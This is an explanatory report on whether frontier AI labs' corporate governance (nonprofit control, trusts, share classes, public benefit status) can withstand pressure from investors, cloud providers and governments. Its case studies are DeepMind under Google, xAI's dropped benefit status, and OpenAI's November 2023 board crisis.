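# Whether AI labs' governance can resist government and big-tech influence over AGI

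## Who could steer an AI lab, and what a lab's governance consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though contracts and company charters define it in other ways. A few companies, known as frontier labs, are trying to build it by training AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are among the best known. The work takes enormous amounts of money and computing power, which labs get from investors, chip makers and cloud providers (companies that rent out computing power at scale, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft). Labs also depend on governments, which are large customers and can permit or forbid what labs do.

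OpenAI and Anthropic both profess a mission meant to limit the pursuit of profit, and both have unusual legal arrangements to protect it. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the company's board. Legal scholars and the labs disagree about whether such arrangements can protect the mission when a large investor, a supplier or a state wants something else.

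### The steering argument

The pessimistic view goes like this:

1. Training frontier models takes capital and computing power that few can supply.
2. Suppliers and investors gain leverage over the lab from this.
3. States hold legal force over labs and have strategic reasons to use it.
4. When suppliers, investors or states press, a company's internal rules give way.
5. So large incumbents or states will end up steering what the labs build.

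Different writers defend different steps of this argument. Premises 1 to 4 are empirical, though some are much easier to check than others. Step 5 is a forecast that needs a little more support than those four premises provide.

Premise 1 is the easiest to check, at least for computing power. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, against revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, argues more broadly that a handful of firms control the cloud infrastructure, data and labour that AI needs, and that for over a decade they have also shaped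 what researchers count as progress. The premise is weaker for capital, because a lab that investors are keen to own can raise money from many sources but can get chips from only a few. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it raised most of its new money through the stock market, with $81.3 billion from the public offering, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported, and another $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

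On premise 2, investors in a young company normally ask for some control along with their shares. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms usually take board seats and preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary shares lack. They often end up with most of the votes, and through the board they influence who runs the company and whether to sell it. If the company later runs short of money, new investors may insist on a board of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic do not fit this pattern, so for them the premise depends less on votes than on the labs' need for next year's computing power, which gives them reason to listen to whoever sells it. But Amazon and Google also need Anthropic to do well. At the offer price, each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal, and either would reduce the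 value of its own shares by pressing Anthropic hard.

States can clearly compel companies (premise 3). In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence. A supply-chain-risk designation, a government finding that a supplier threatens national security, can bar a company from defence work. Anthropic listed the Pentagon among the risks it disclosed to investors (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Fortune).

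It is less clear how far state power reaches. Myers West points out that the largest technology firms have more economic power than many nations and have been willing to use it against policies they oppose. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, add that governments can regulate only within their borders, and that they depend on the same companies for their own operations and sometimes for tax revenue. Premise 3 therefore looks strong for the United States, where the leading labs are based, and much weaker for most other countries. Where a state does have reach, the concentration in premise 1 makes the labs easier to influence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues in favour of regulation that governments can follow developments at the frontier without a large increase in their own capacity, because so few firms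 work there.

Most of the dispute is over premise 4. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) use the term "mission guardians" for people such as OpenAI's nonprofit directors or Anthropic's trustees, who can override investors and answer only to themselves. They collect versions of what they call the standard critique, which applies premise 4 to investors and business partners. Roberto Tallarita doubts that any clever structure can restrain the profit motive in firms that need so much cash. Gad Weiss points to investors who pay in stages and can threaten to withhold the next instalment, technology partners with their own interests, and founders too valuable to antagonize. A *Harvard Law Review* note argues that employees paid in shares will also care more about profit than about the mission.

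Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little. Their own worry is that guardians may do too much, and their main example is an ice-cream company. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board under independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to preserve the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli licensee. Several American states divested from Unilever, which lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream in perpetuity, so the directors had brought about the opposite of what they wanted. (Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the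 paper.)

The directors did not give way, which counts against the standard critique, but the owner still got its way, as premise 4 predicts. The sample is also tiny. As far as Fried and Reiter can tell, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with the investors' interests from the start.

Another explanation for the failures is that the arrangements were badly designed. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo 2024) examines how OpenAI handled warnings about dangerous capabilities at the time. A safety advisory group decided which warnings reached the board, but the chief executive chose the group's members, so the board relied on his appointees for the information it needed to check him. Caputo's model is the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered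 14-year terms and whose funding does not come from Congress. He would give safety staff similar protection against removal and a budget that does not depend on the company's growth. He thinks some outside regulation would still be necessary, and that democratic oversight serves the public good better than anything a company does internally. Someone who shares that view might think a lab is right to yield to a government.

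Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most direct denial of premise 4. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes a message he wrote on the day Anthropic went public, which said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." A promise is weak evidence of what a company will do under strain. This one is more credible about business than about politics, because Anthropic's founders hold enough votes to outvote the other shareholders on most matters, but those votes give them no power over a government.

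Even if premises 1 to 4 all hold, the conclusion still requires that the outsiders want something definite and don't cancel each other out. Incumbents and states may well oppose each other, and a cloud provider that has invested heavily in a lab might defend it against a government. Founders could also end up in charge. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-registration filing as leaving the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, with the power to overrule the trust if the employees join them. It is also possible that nobody will steer. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe companies, investors and countries each moving faster than any of them thinks wise, with no one in a position to refuse. Myers West, who accepts premises 1 and 2 about as fully as anyone, insists that the trajectory is not inevitable and that regulators could change it.

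The conclusion could also hold even if premise 4 fails. Fried and Reiter expect that if one or two labs turn down profitable work for the sake of their missions, competitors without guardians will rush to take it. A government or cloud provider that one lab refuses can go to another, so a lab could successfully resist and still change little, unless it had something its rivals lacked.

### What an outsider may want from a lab

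An outsider who wants to steer a lab may have any of several aims, and a defence against one can be useless against another. The outsider may want *ownership*, which brings a share of the profits and, if the shares carry votes, some influence over who runs the company. It may want *early or exclusive access*, so that it can use a model before competitors do or instead of them. It may want *a say over permitted uses*, such as whether a military customer may use a model for purposes that the lab's own terms forbid. Or it may want *a say over pace and release*, which covers how fast the lab trains stronger models and whether it releases finished ones.

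A cloud provider could plausibly want the first two and care little about the rest. A defence ministry may have no interest in shares. A partner with non-voting stock cannot vote in board elections but can still ask for exclusive access in a supply contract. Pace differs in that a lab can lose control of it without any outside demand. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, a company can slow its own work but not that of the others. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will voluntarily let outside evaluators in but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

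### How a company is controlled

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, as are 68.2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, according to Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, shareholders elect a board of directors, which manages the company's business or directs those who do. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can normally remove any director, with or without cause.

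*The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide, explains that executives run the company day to day and the board hires and fires them. A shareholder with most of the votes therefore controls the chief executive indirectly, because it can replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive.

The same subchapter of the code allows two exceptions to this pattern that matter for labs. First, a company's charter may give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Only holders of that class can then vote to remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's trust depends on this rule, because investors could buy every ordinary share and still have no vote on the directors the trust elects. Second, a company may stagger its board so that only a third of the directors come up for election each year. Shareholders can then remove a director only for cause,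 unless the charter provides otherwise, and an unfriendly majority has to win two annual elections to take control of the board. Anthropic plans to stagger its board once most of its co-founders have left, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

Investors can also gain influence over a company by contract. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code allows a corporation to make contracts with current or prospective shareholders despite the board's general authority to manage the company. An investor's voting power therefore may not show all of its influence.

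Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for the company and its shareholders. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. These duties give little help to a shareholder who simply disagrees with the board's strategy. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court will not second-guess a decision that a board without conflicts of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly.

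The duty of loyalty limits how a lab's directors can respond to governments. According to the State of Delaware's guide, directors may not have a company break the law to make a profit, and must make a good-faith effort to see that it complies with regulation. Their own duties therefore favour obeying a lawful government order. A lab's board can dispute that the order is lawful, or try to get the law changed, but it has no general licence to refuse.

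### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the benefit named in its charter is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it over the long run.

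This protects a board that wants to put the mission first. Directors who turn down a lucrative deal for safety reasons can point to the balancing duty if shareholders complain. They satisfy that duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve. But a board that takes the lucrative deal gets the same protection. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* notes that Delaware law permits a PBC's board to choose profit over purpose. Not For Private Gain, an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring, objected that directors of a PBC would have no primary duty to advance the charitable mission. PBC status also doesn't change who elects the board, so shareholders who dislike a mission-minded board can vote it out unless another arrangement prevents it.

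Only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares can sue to enforce the balance. If the shares trade on a national exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The public benefit does not give directors a duty to its beneficiaries, so a member of the public harmed by an AI system cannot sue them for neglecting it.

Those thresholds are far apart for Anthropic. At the offer price of $83 a share, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 2% stake would have cost around $22 billion, and only a few of the very largest holders could have met that threshold. Since the shares began trading on 19 November 2026, a $2 million stake has been enough. That is about 24,000 shares at the offer price, or roughly 0.0002% of the company, so a modest pension fund could bring a case. A PBC that stays private keeps the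 2% threshold.

Even the lower bar is unusual. Open Casebook notes that the code sets no minimum holding for a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, in an ordinary corporation. Enforcing a PBC's public purpose therefore takes a bigger stake than enforcing an ordinary company's duty to its shareholders. The rule has also tightened. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) allowed holders above the threshold to bring a derivative suit, while the present wording bars anyone below it from bringing any type of action. Pioneers Post's *Is OpenAI impact washing by becoming a public benefit corporation?* (2024) reported criticism that Delaware's 2020 amendments could let a company take credit for balancing profit with purpose while escaping accountability for it.

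A plaintiff who gets into court then faces the lenient "sound judgment" test. Variant's *AI Governance*, a post on an investment firm's blog, claims that no court has held a company to its public-benefit mission in the fifteen years since the first PBC statute, and that a winning plaintiff could get only an order to change course, not money. The reporting duty is also light. A PBC must send shareholders a progress statement at least every two years, but it need not publish the statement unless its own charter or bylaws require it. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt, in an abstract reproduced by LexBlog, suggests that the statute fits OpenAI poorly partly because Delaware wrote it for businesses that were adding a public purpose, whereas OpenAI was a mission-driven body that wanted to legitimise profit.

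By itself, public benefit corporation (PBC) status mostly allows a lab's board to resist outside influence. It does little to make a reluctant board resist, and whether directors are reluctant depends on who chose them.

### What else stands in the way

Labs and those around them have a number of further protections, alone or in combination:

- A controlling nonprofit appoints the company's directors and, unlike a PBC, may not pay out profits to shareholders of its own.
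- A trust holds a special class of shares with the right to elect directors, as the Long-Term Benefit Trust does with Anthropic's Class T stock.
- Founder shares give founders votes out of proportion to their stake, as with the single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters at Anthropic.
- Non-voting shares let a partner invest without gaining influence over elections, which is the role of Anthropic's Class N stock, held mainly by strategic business partners.
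- Usage terms in contracts forbid customers, governments included, to use a model for certain purposes.
- Staff can threaten to leave, as nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees did in November 2023, though Fan and Nguyen recount that they did it to bring back a chief executive whom the mission's guardians had dismissed.
- Courts can block a company or a government if someone entitled to sue persuades them, which Elon Musk failed to do in his suit over OpenAI when a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported.
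- Outside regulators can attach conditions to what a lab wants to do, and OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to Lawfare.

The nonprofit, the trust and the special share classes all work through votes. They may protect a lab well against an investor but hardly at all against a state, which doesn't need shareholder votes to influence a lab. To resist a state, a lab has its contract terms, its staff and the courts. Regulators can shield a lab's mission from its investors, but they are part of the state, so they may be colleagues of officials who want the lab to do something else.

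Each case below covers who wanted what from the lab, what leverage they used to try to get it, which mechanism stood in the way, and what happened. The outcome matters most, because a charter can grant powers that nobody ever exercises. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the same standard to the power to halt an AI system: "A stop authority that has never been used or tested is a claim".

Answers to these questions will probably give too much weight to public conflicts, because a lab that gives way quietly, or a cloud provider that drops a demand after one phone call, leaves little evidence for outsiders to find. At Ben & Jerry's, the guardians and the owner settled their conflicts privately for about two decades before one made the news.

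## Google DeepMind and xAI, labs owned by larger companies

Google DeepMind and xAI each belong to a larger company that chooses the lab's directors and funds it. Any safeguard for the lab's mission therefore has to hold even when the parent company opposes it. The parent also decides whether the lab resists pressure from a government. Both labs began with commitments that seemed to protect their missions.

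### DeepMind's conditions of sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, and sold it to Google in 2014. tianpan.co (2026), discussing *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, gives the price as $650 million, while *Book Review*, an essay on the same book, gives $500 million. According to the essay, they sold because the route to superintelligence would have been slower and riskier without outside backing, which is close to premise 1 of the steering argument.

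The founders set conditions, including some independence from Google. Google also reportedly promised not to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, and agreed to an ethics board to oversee it. Google and DeepMind declined to say who sat on the board. It reportedly met only once, in 2015, at SpaceX, the rocket company of Elon Musk, who later founded xAI.

Ben & Jerry's secured much more independence from Unilever than DeepMind did from Google. Ben & Jerry's had independent directors who could overrule Unilever and sometimes did, but there is no public sign that DeepMind's ethics board ever overruled anyone. Neither Google nor DeepMind published the terms of their agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepMind's founders could have sued Google for breaking them. The founders also worked for Google after the sale, so they would have had to sue their own employer.

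### The attempt to become independent

The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) carries an extract from Parmy Olson's May 2021 Wall Street Journal report on the talks. According to the extract, the founders' ideas included a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, writes that they also proposed a partial spin-out.

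These proposals would have protected DeepMind to different degrees. A partial spin-out would presumably have left Google with shares and any votes they carried. A nonprofit has no shareholders to vote out its directors, so becoming one could have ended Google's control, but DeepMind would still have needed Google's money.

In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over. The founders had asked for a check on their owner, but he said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications.

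Google's motive can only be inferred. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) presumes that Google wanted control of the technology, and notes that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called AI the key to the company's future. techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* describes a parent company that was covering DeepMind's large losses and badly wanted some money back. The two explanations are plausible and compatible. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had spent billions of dollars on AI, and its directors would have struggled to explain to shareholders why they were giving up control of the results.

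DeepMind had little leverage over Google. The founders could resign and perhaps take researchers with them, but Google owned the shares and supplied the money and the computers. This case supports premise 2 (that funders gain leverage) better than premise 4 (that internal rules give way under pressure), because by 2021 DeepMind had hardly any internal rules left.

Two years later, in April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, as ChatGPT drew users and attention to OpenAI. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as a move to keep from falling behind in the AI race, and Google said it would "significantly accelerate" progress. DeepMind had lost its bid for independence, but its founder, Hassabis, was put in charge of the combined unit and gained influence over AI at one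 of the world's richest companies. Anyone who trusts Hassabis may consider that a good exchange, though he holds the position only as long as Google wants him there.

DeepMind also got money from the exchange. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby credits Google and Hassabis together with a comeback that put OpenAI into a "code red" at the end of 2025. Axios adds that Google was using proportionally less debt than the other big cloud companies to pay for its AI build-out. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, DeepMind does not have to raise money from investors or commit itself to a rival's data centres, so Google's ownership has protected it fairly well from other big tech companies.

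### The weapons pledge and the Pentagon

Google's position on military work has changed twice. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. In response to staff pressure, Google publicly committed not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, as Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* recounts. It also withdrew from Maven, in 2019 according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

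In February 2025 Google removed the commitment from its website. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote a public post about the new principles, though Mint calls the removal quiet. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. Hassabis had reportedly helped make the exclusion of military work a condition of the sale, and eleven years later he was defending a policy without it. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether he changed his mind or adopted the view his job required.

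In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon run its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Google was one of seven AI companies to reach such agreements, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026).

Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* relays a report by The Information on the terms. The agreements rule out domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons projects "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the companies have no right to control or veto what the government does with the technology, so the Pentagon decides what counts as appropriate, at least initially. A usage term protects a lab's mission much less if the lab cannot stop a customer who interprets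 it loosely.

The government may not have had to press Google to sign. Google wants public-sector customers for its cloud business, and in 2021 it and Amazon had taken on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. But management also knew that refusing could be expensive, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for turning down comparable terms (Fortune, 2026). Either motive could explain why Google signed. A state may find it easier to steer a lab through a parent company with other business to sell, because the parent has its own commercial reasons to agree.

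### What DeepMind's staff could do

With the founders inside Google's management and the pledge gone, opposition to military work came mainly from employees. More than 600 of them signed an open letter against the classified deal, according to Fortune. They were a small fraction of Google's staff of well over 100,000 and far fewer than the thousands who signed in 2018, and Google kept the contract.

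HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* describes the London campaign by following Sofia Liguori, an engineer who applied machine learning to electrical grids. In February 2026 she helped organise a demonstration outside the office, with banners reading "No AI in the kill chain". The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she stopped working and used up her sick leave and holiday. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that she resigned in October over the company's military contracts. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), the BBC spoke about the same issue to several workers, some of whom had also recently resigned. Google rejects the premise that its technology is harming civilians.

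The union drive has gone further than the petitions. In the spring of 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, jointly with another union, Unite. They had four main demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries
- the return of the 2018 commitment
- an independent ethics body
- a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds

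Only existing CWU members took part in the vote to unionise at DeepMind, and Google pointed out that its workforce had held no such vote. Some news outlets had reported in headlines that DeepMind's staff voted to unionise.

On 20 May Google turned down voluntary recognition and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), the parties had 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend, and if the talks failed the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee to impose recognition. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) presented the talks as a historic first. By 1 December the unions were awaiting a ballot of the roughly 1,200 staff in London, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*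 (2026), a sympathetic account in a newsletter published by a labour-advocacy agency.

The unions could win that ballot and still have no right to bargain over Pentagon contracts. In Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, a Google spokesperson described the request as one to negotiate on "pay, hours and holiday". Steinhorn reports that management now argues that the law limits employees to such subjects and excludes contracts and technologies. Semafor, which has no stake in the dispute, likewise says that British law confines unions to matters like working conditions. It adds that a union could still embarrass Google and might lead the company to slow its investment in Britain.

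The staff have leverage mainly because Google would struggle to replace them. Steinhorn writes that DeepMind is so worried about losing researchers that it has had no layoffs in years, and the CWU has talked of "research strikes", in which staff would hold back work likely to improve products such as Gemini. Liguori thinks that petitions were too weak and that staff should have gone on strike. OpenAI's employees got their way within days in November 2023, but nearly all of them had threatened to leave. DeepMind's campaign has not shown nearly that much support, and the ballot will be the first good measure of it.

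Google has made some concessions on how staff may organise and speak. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company agreed in November to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. DeepMind's employment contracts bar researchers for life from disparaging the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that staff complained publicly that this kept them from speaking about AI. Steinhorn reports that the company has been looking to amend the clause since Liguori made her contract public. Such a change would matter because a lab's staff can't warn outsiders about pressure from an owner or a government if their contracts forbid it. On military work, Google had met none of the four demands by December.

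### xAI's disappearing public benefit

xAI gave up its public-benefit commitment without any visible struggle. Musk founded the company in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to produce a material benefit for society and the environment, taken together. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required an outsider to assess xAI's compliance every year and the company to publish a report. On paper, this was stricter than Delaware's reporting rule.

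xAI had removed the public-benefit language from its charter by 9 May 2024, according to Sacra's *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status*, which cites Nevada records. Musk was in litigation with OpenAI at the time, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* notes, and was accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology later found the filings and accused xAI of using the status for publicity. CNBC reported the change in 2025. According to a summary of that report on Dailymotion, xAI had never published an impact report, and one of Musk's lawyers was still calling it a public benefit corporation in court papers in May 2025, a year after the change.

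No investor or government is on record asking for the change. xAI raised $6 billion in the same month, according to a source cited by Fan and Nguyen, and new investors might have preferred a company without the extra duty, but nobody has shown a link. The simpler explanation is that Musk controlled the company and found the status inconvenient or pointless. Either way, the legal form offered no resistance because the people it was supposed to constrain could remove it.

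xAI merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined company in February 2026. Musk holds a majority of the votes at SpaceX, so he can choose the directors who oversee the lab. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. At xAI such a committee might produce useful records and give its members a duty to ask questions, but Musk could replace any member who gave an unwelcome answer.

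### Whether a listed parent is a better owner

A defender of Google could say that DeepMind is subject to checks that a founder with outright control of a lab, as at xAI, can do without. Alphabet is a listed company, so it has to publish audited accounts, and it answers to pension funds, regulators and courts in many countries. Google DeepMind also has internal review bodies, including a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council under Legg.

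The argument has some force, but less than it first appears to. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so the pension funds can seldom win a vote against them. Most of those funds own the shares for the returns anyway, and would be unlikely to object to a government contract. Members of the review councils work for the managers they are meant to check, a weakness Caputo also found in OpenAI's safety group. The wider audience does make it harder to drop a commitment unnoticed. Reporters covered Google's new principles within a day, while xAI's change of status went unnoticed for more than a year.

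Neither kind of owner has kept its lab out of military work. Mint lists xAI among the companies with Pentagon deals comparable to Google's. SpaceX earns a great deal from launching American military satellites, which gives Musk a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government. But the government has few other rockets it can use, so Musk could probably refuse a demand at less risk than most lab owners. Whether xAI refused would depend on what Musk wanted at the time, because the company no longer has a stated public benefit to weigh against his wishes.

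## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

DeepMind and xAI have owners who can outvote anyone inside the lab, but OpenAI in 2023 did not. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and Microsoft, its largest investor, had no seat on it. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had the legal right to do. Five days later Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

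### The structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit without shareholders. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), Ilya Sutskever, a founder and later chief scientist, testified that the founders had concluded by 2017 that they needed a very large computer and began to discuss for-profit ways of getting one.

In 2019 OpenAI settled on a "capped-profit" subsidiary. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Fan and Nguyen describe the safeguards around this subsidiary. The nonprofit controlled it through a company it wholly owned, and the nonprofit's directors had to put the mission ahead of profit. Most of them had to be independent, and the independent directors held no equity. The board would also decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, which Microsoft's licence did not cover.

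Microsoft invested $13 billion in three deals, in 2019, 2021 and 2023. It received a share of the profits but no votes. Its contracts also gave it, among other things, an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology (OpenAI could sell them too), the right to place 20 of its employees at OpenAI, and a part in "major decisions" that affected commercial use. Much of its investment was cloud computing instead of cash. According to a Semafor headline that Fan and Nguyen cite, OpenAI had received only a fraction of the latest $10 billion when the crisis began.

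Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams, GeekWire reported.

### The five days

The board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was president and chairman, worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

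Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He was waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after a series of departures from the board. The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He didn't send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

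On Friday 17 November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted unanimously to dismiss Altman. They removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as president. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered its work, but gave no example. O'Brien (2023) reported that Microsoft had about a minute's warning and said the same day that it remained committed to Murati, now interim chief executive, and her team. Brockman resigned within hours. Three others also left, including the research director Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

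By Saturday there were reports that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because investors and employees were pressing for their return. At about the same time, the directors were discussing a merger with Anthropic, which might have put Anthropic's Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI, as Drew noted in The Information. Sutskever opposed it and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic soon raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended.

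Murati was using her position to press for Altman's return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. He threatened to resign as well unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there. The same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, by Fan and Nguyen's count, signed a letter to the board threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Murati signed the letter, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

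Many employees had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI had been about to let them sell some of their profit shares to investors, at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, written during the crisis, put the holdings of key staff at $10 million or more each and assumed that the board had ended the sale. The sale was still pending at the end of November, at a reported valuation of $86 billion (Brownell, 2023, *OpenAI adds Microsoft as non-voting member*).

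Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman. The staff letter had asked for him by name. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman faced an internal investigation.

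### What each side could do

| Party | What it could do by law | What it did or threatened |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Dismiss the chief executive, choose a successor, appoint new directors | Dismissed Altman, named two interim chiefs in three days, discussed a merger |
| Microsoft | Use its licence and hire anyone willing to leave, but not vote on directors | Offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and the whole staff, while promising to continue the partnership |
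| Employees | Resign | Threatened to leave almost all at once |
| Other investors | Nothing that bound the board | Pressed for Altman's return |

Nobody could legally compel the board to take Altman back. The most others could do was resign or hire those who left. California, where OpenAI is based, voids most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor.

Microsoft never publicly threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power, and it twice promised to continue the partnership. It may have seen no need for a threat, because the directors knew that OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers and, by Monday, that employees who quit would go to Microsoft.

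### What came out later

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, which Fan and Nguyen quote. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down. It thought the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances had not led to the decision. Altman rejoined the board that month.

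The review's findings call for some caution because the directors who commissioned it had taken office as part of the deal that restored Altman. Sutskever, who had no obvious motive to flatter them, said he knew of nothing that cast doubt on the independence of Taylor or Summers. But his memo gives some reason to doubt the claim that safety played no part in the dismissal. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that was not conducive to developing safe AGI.

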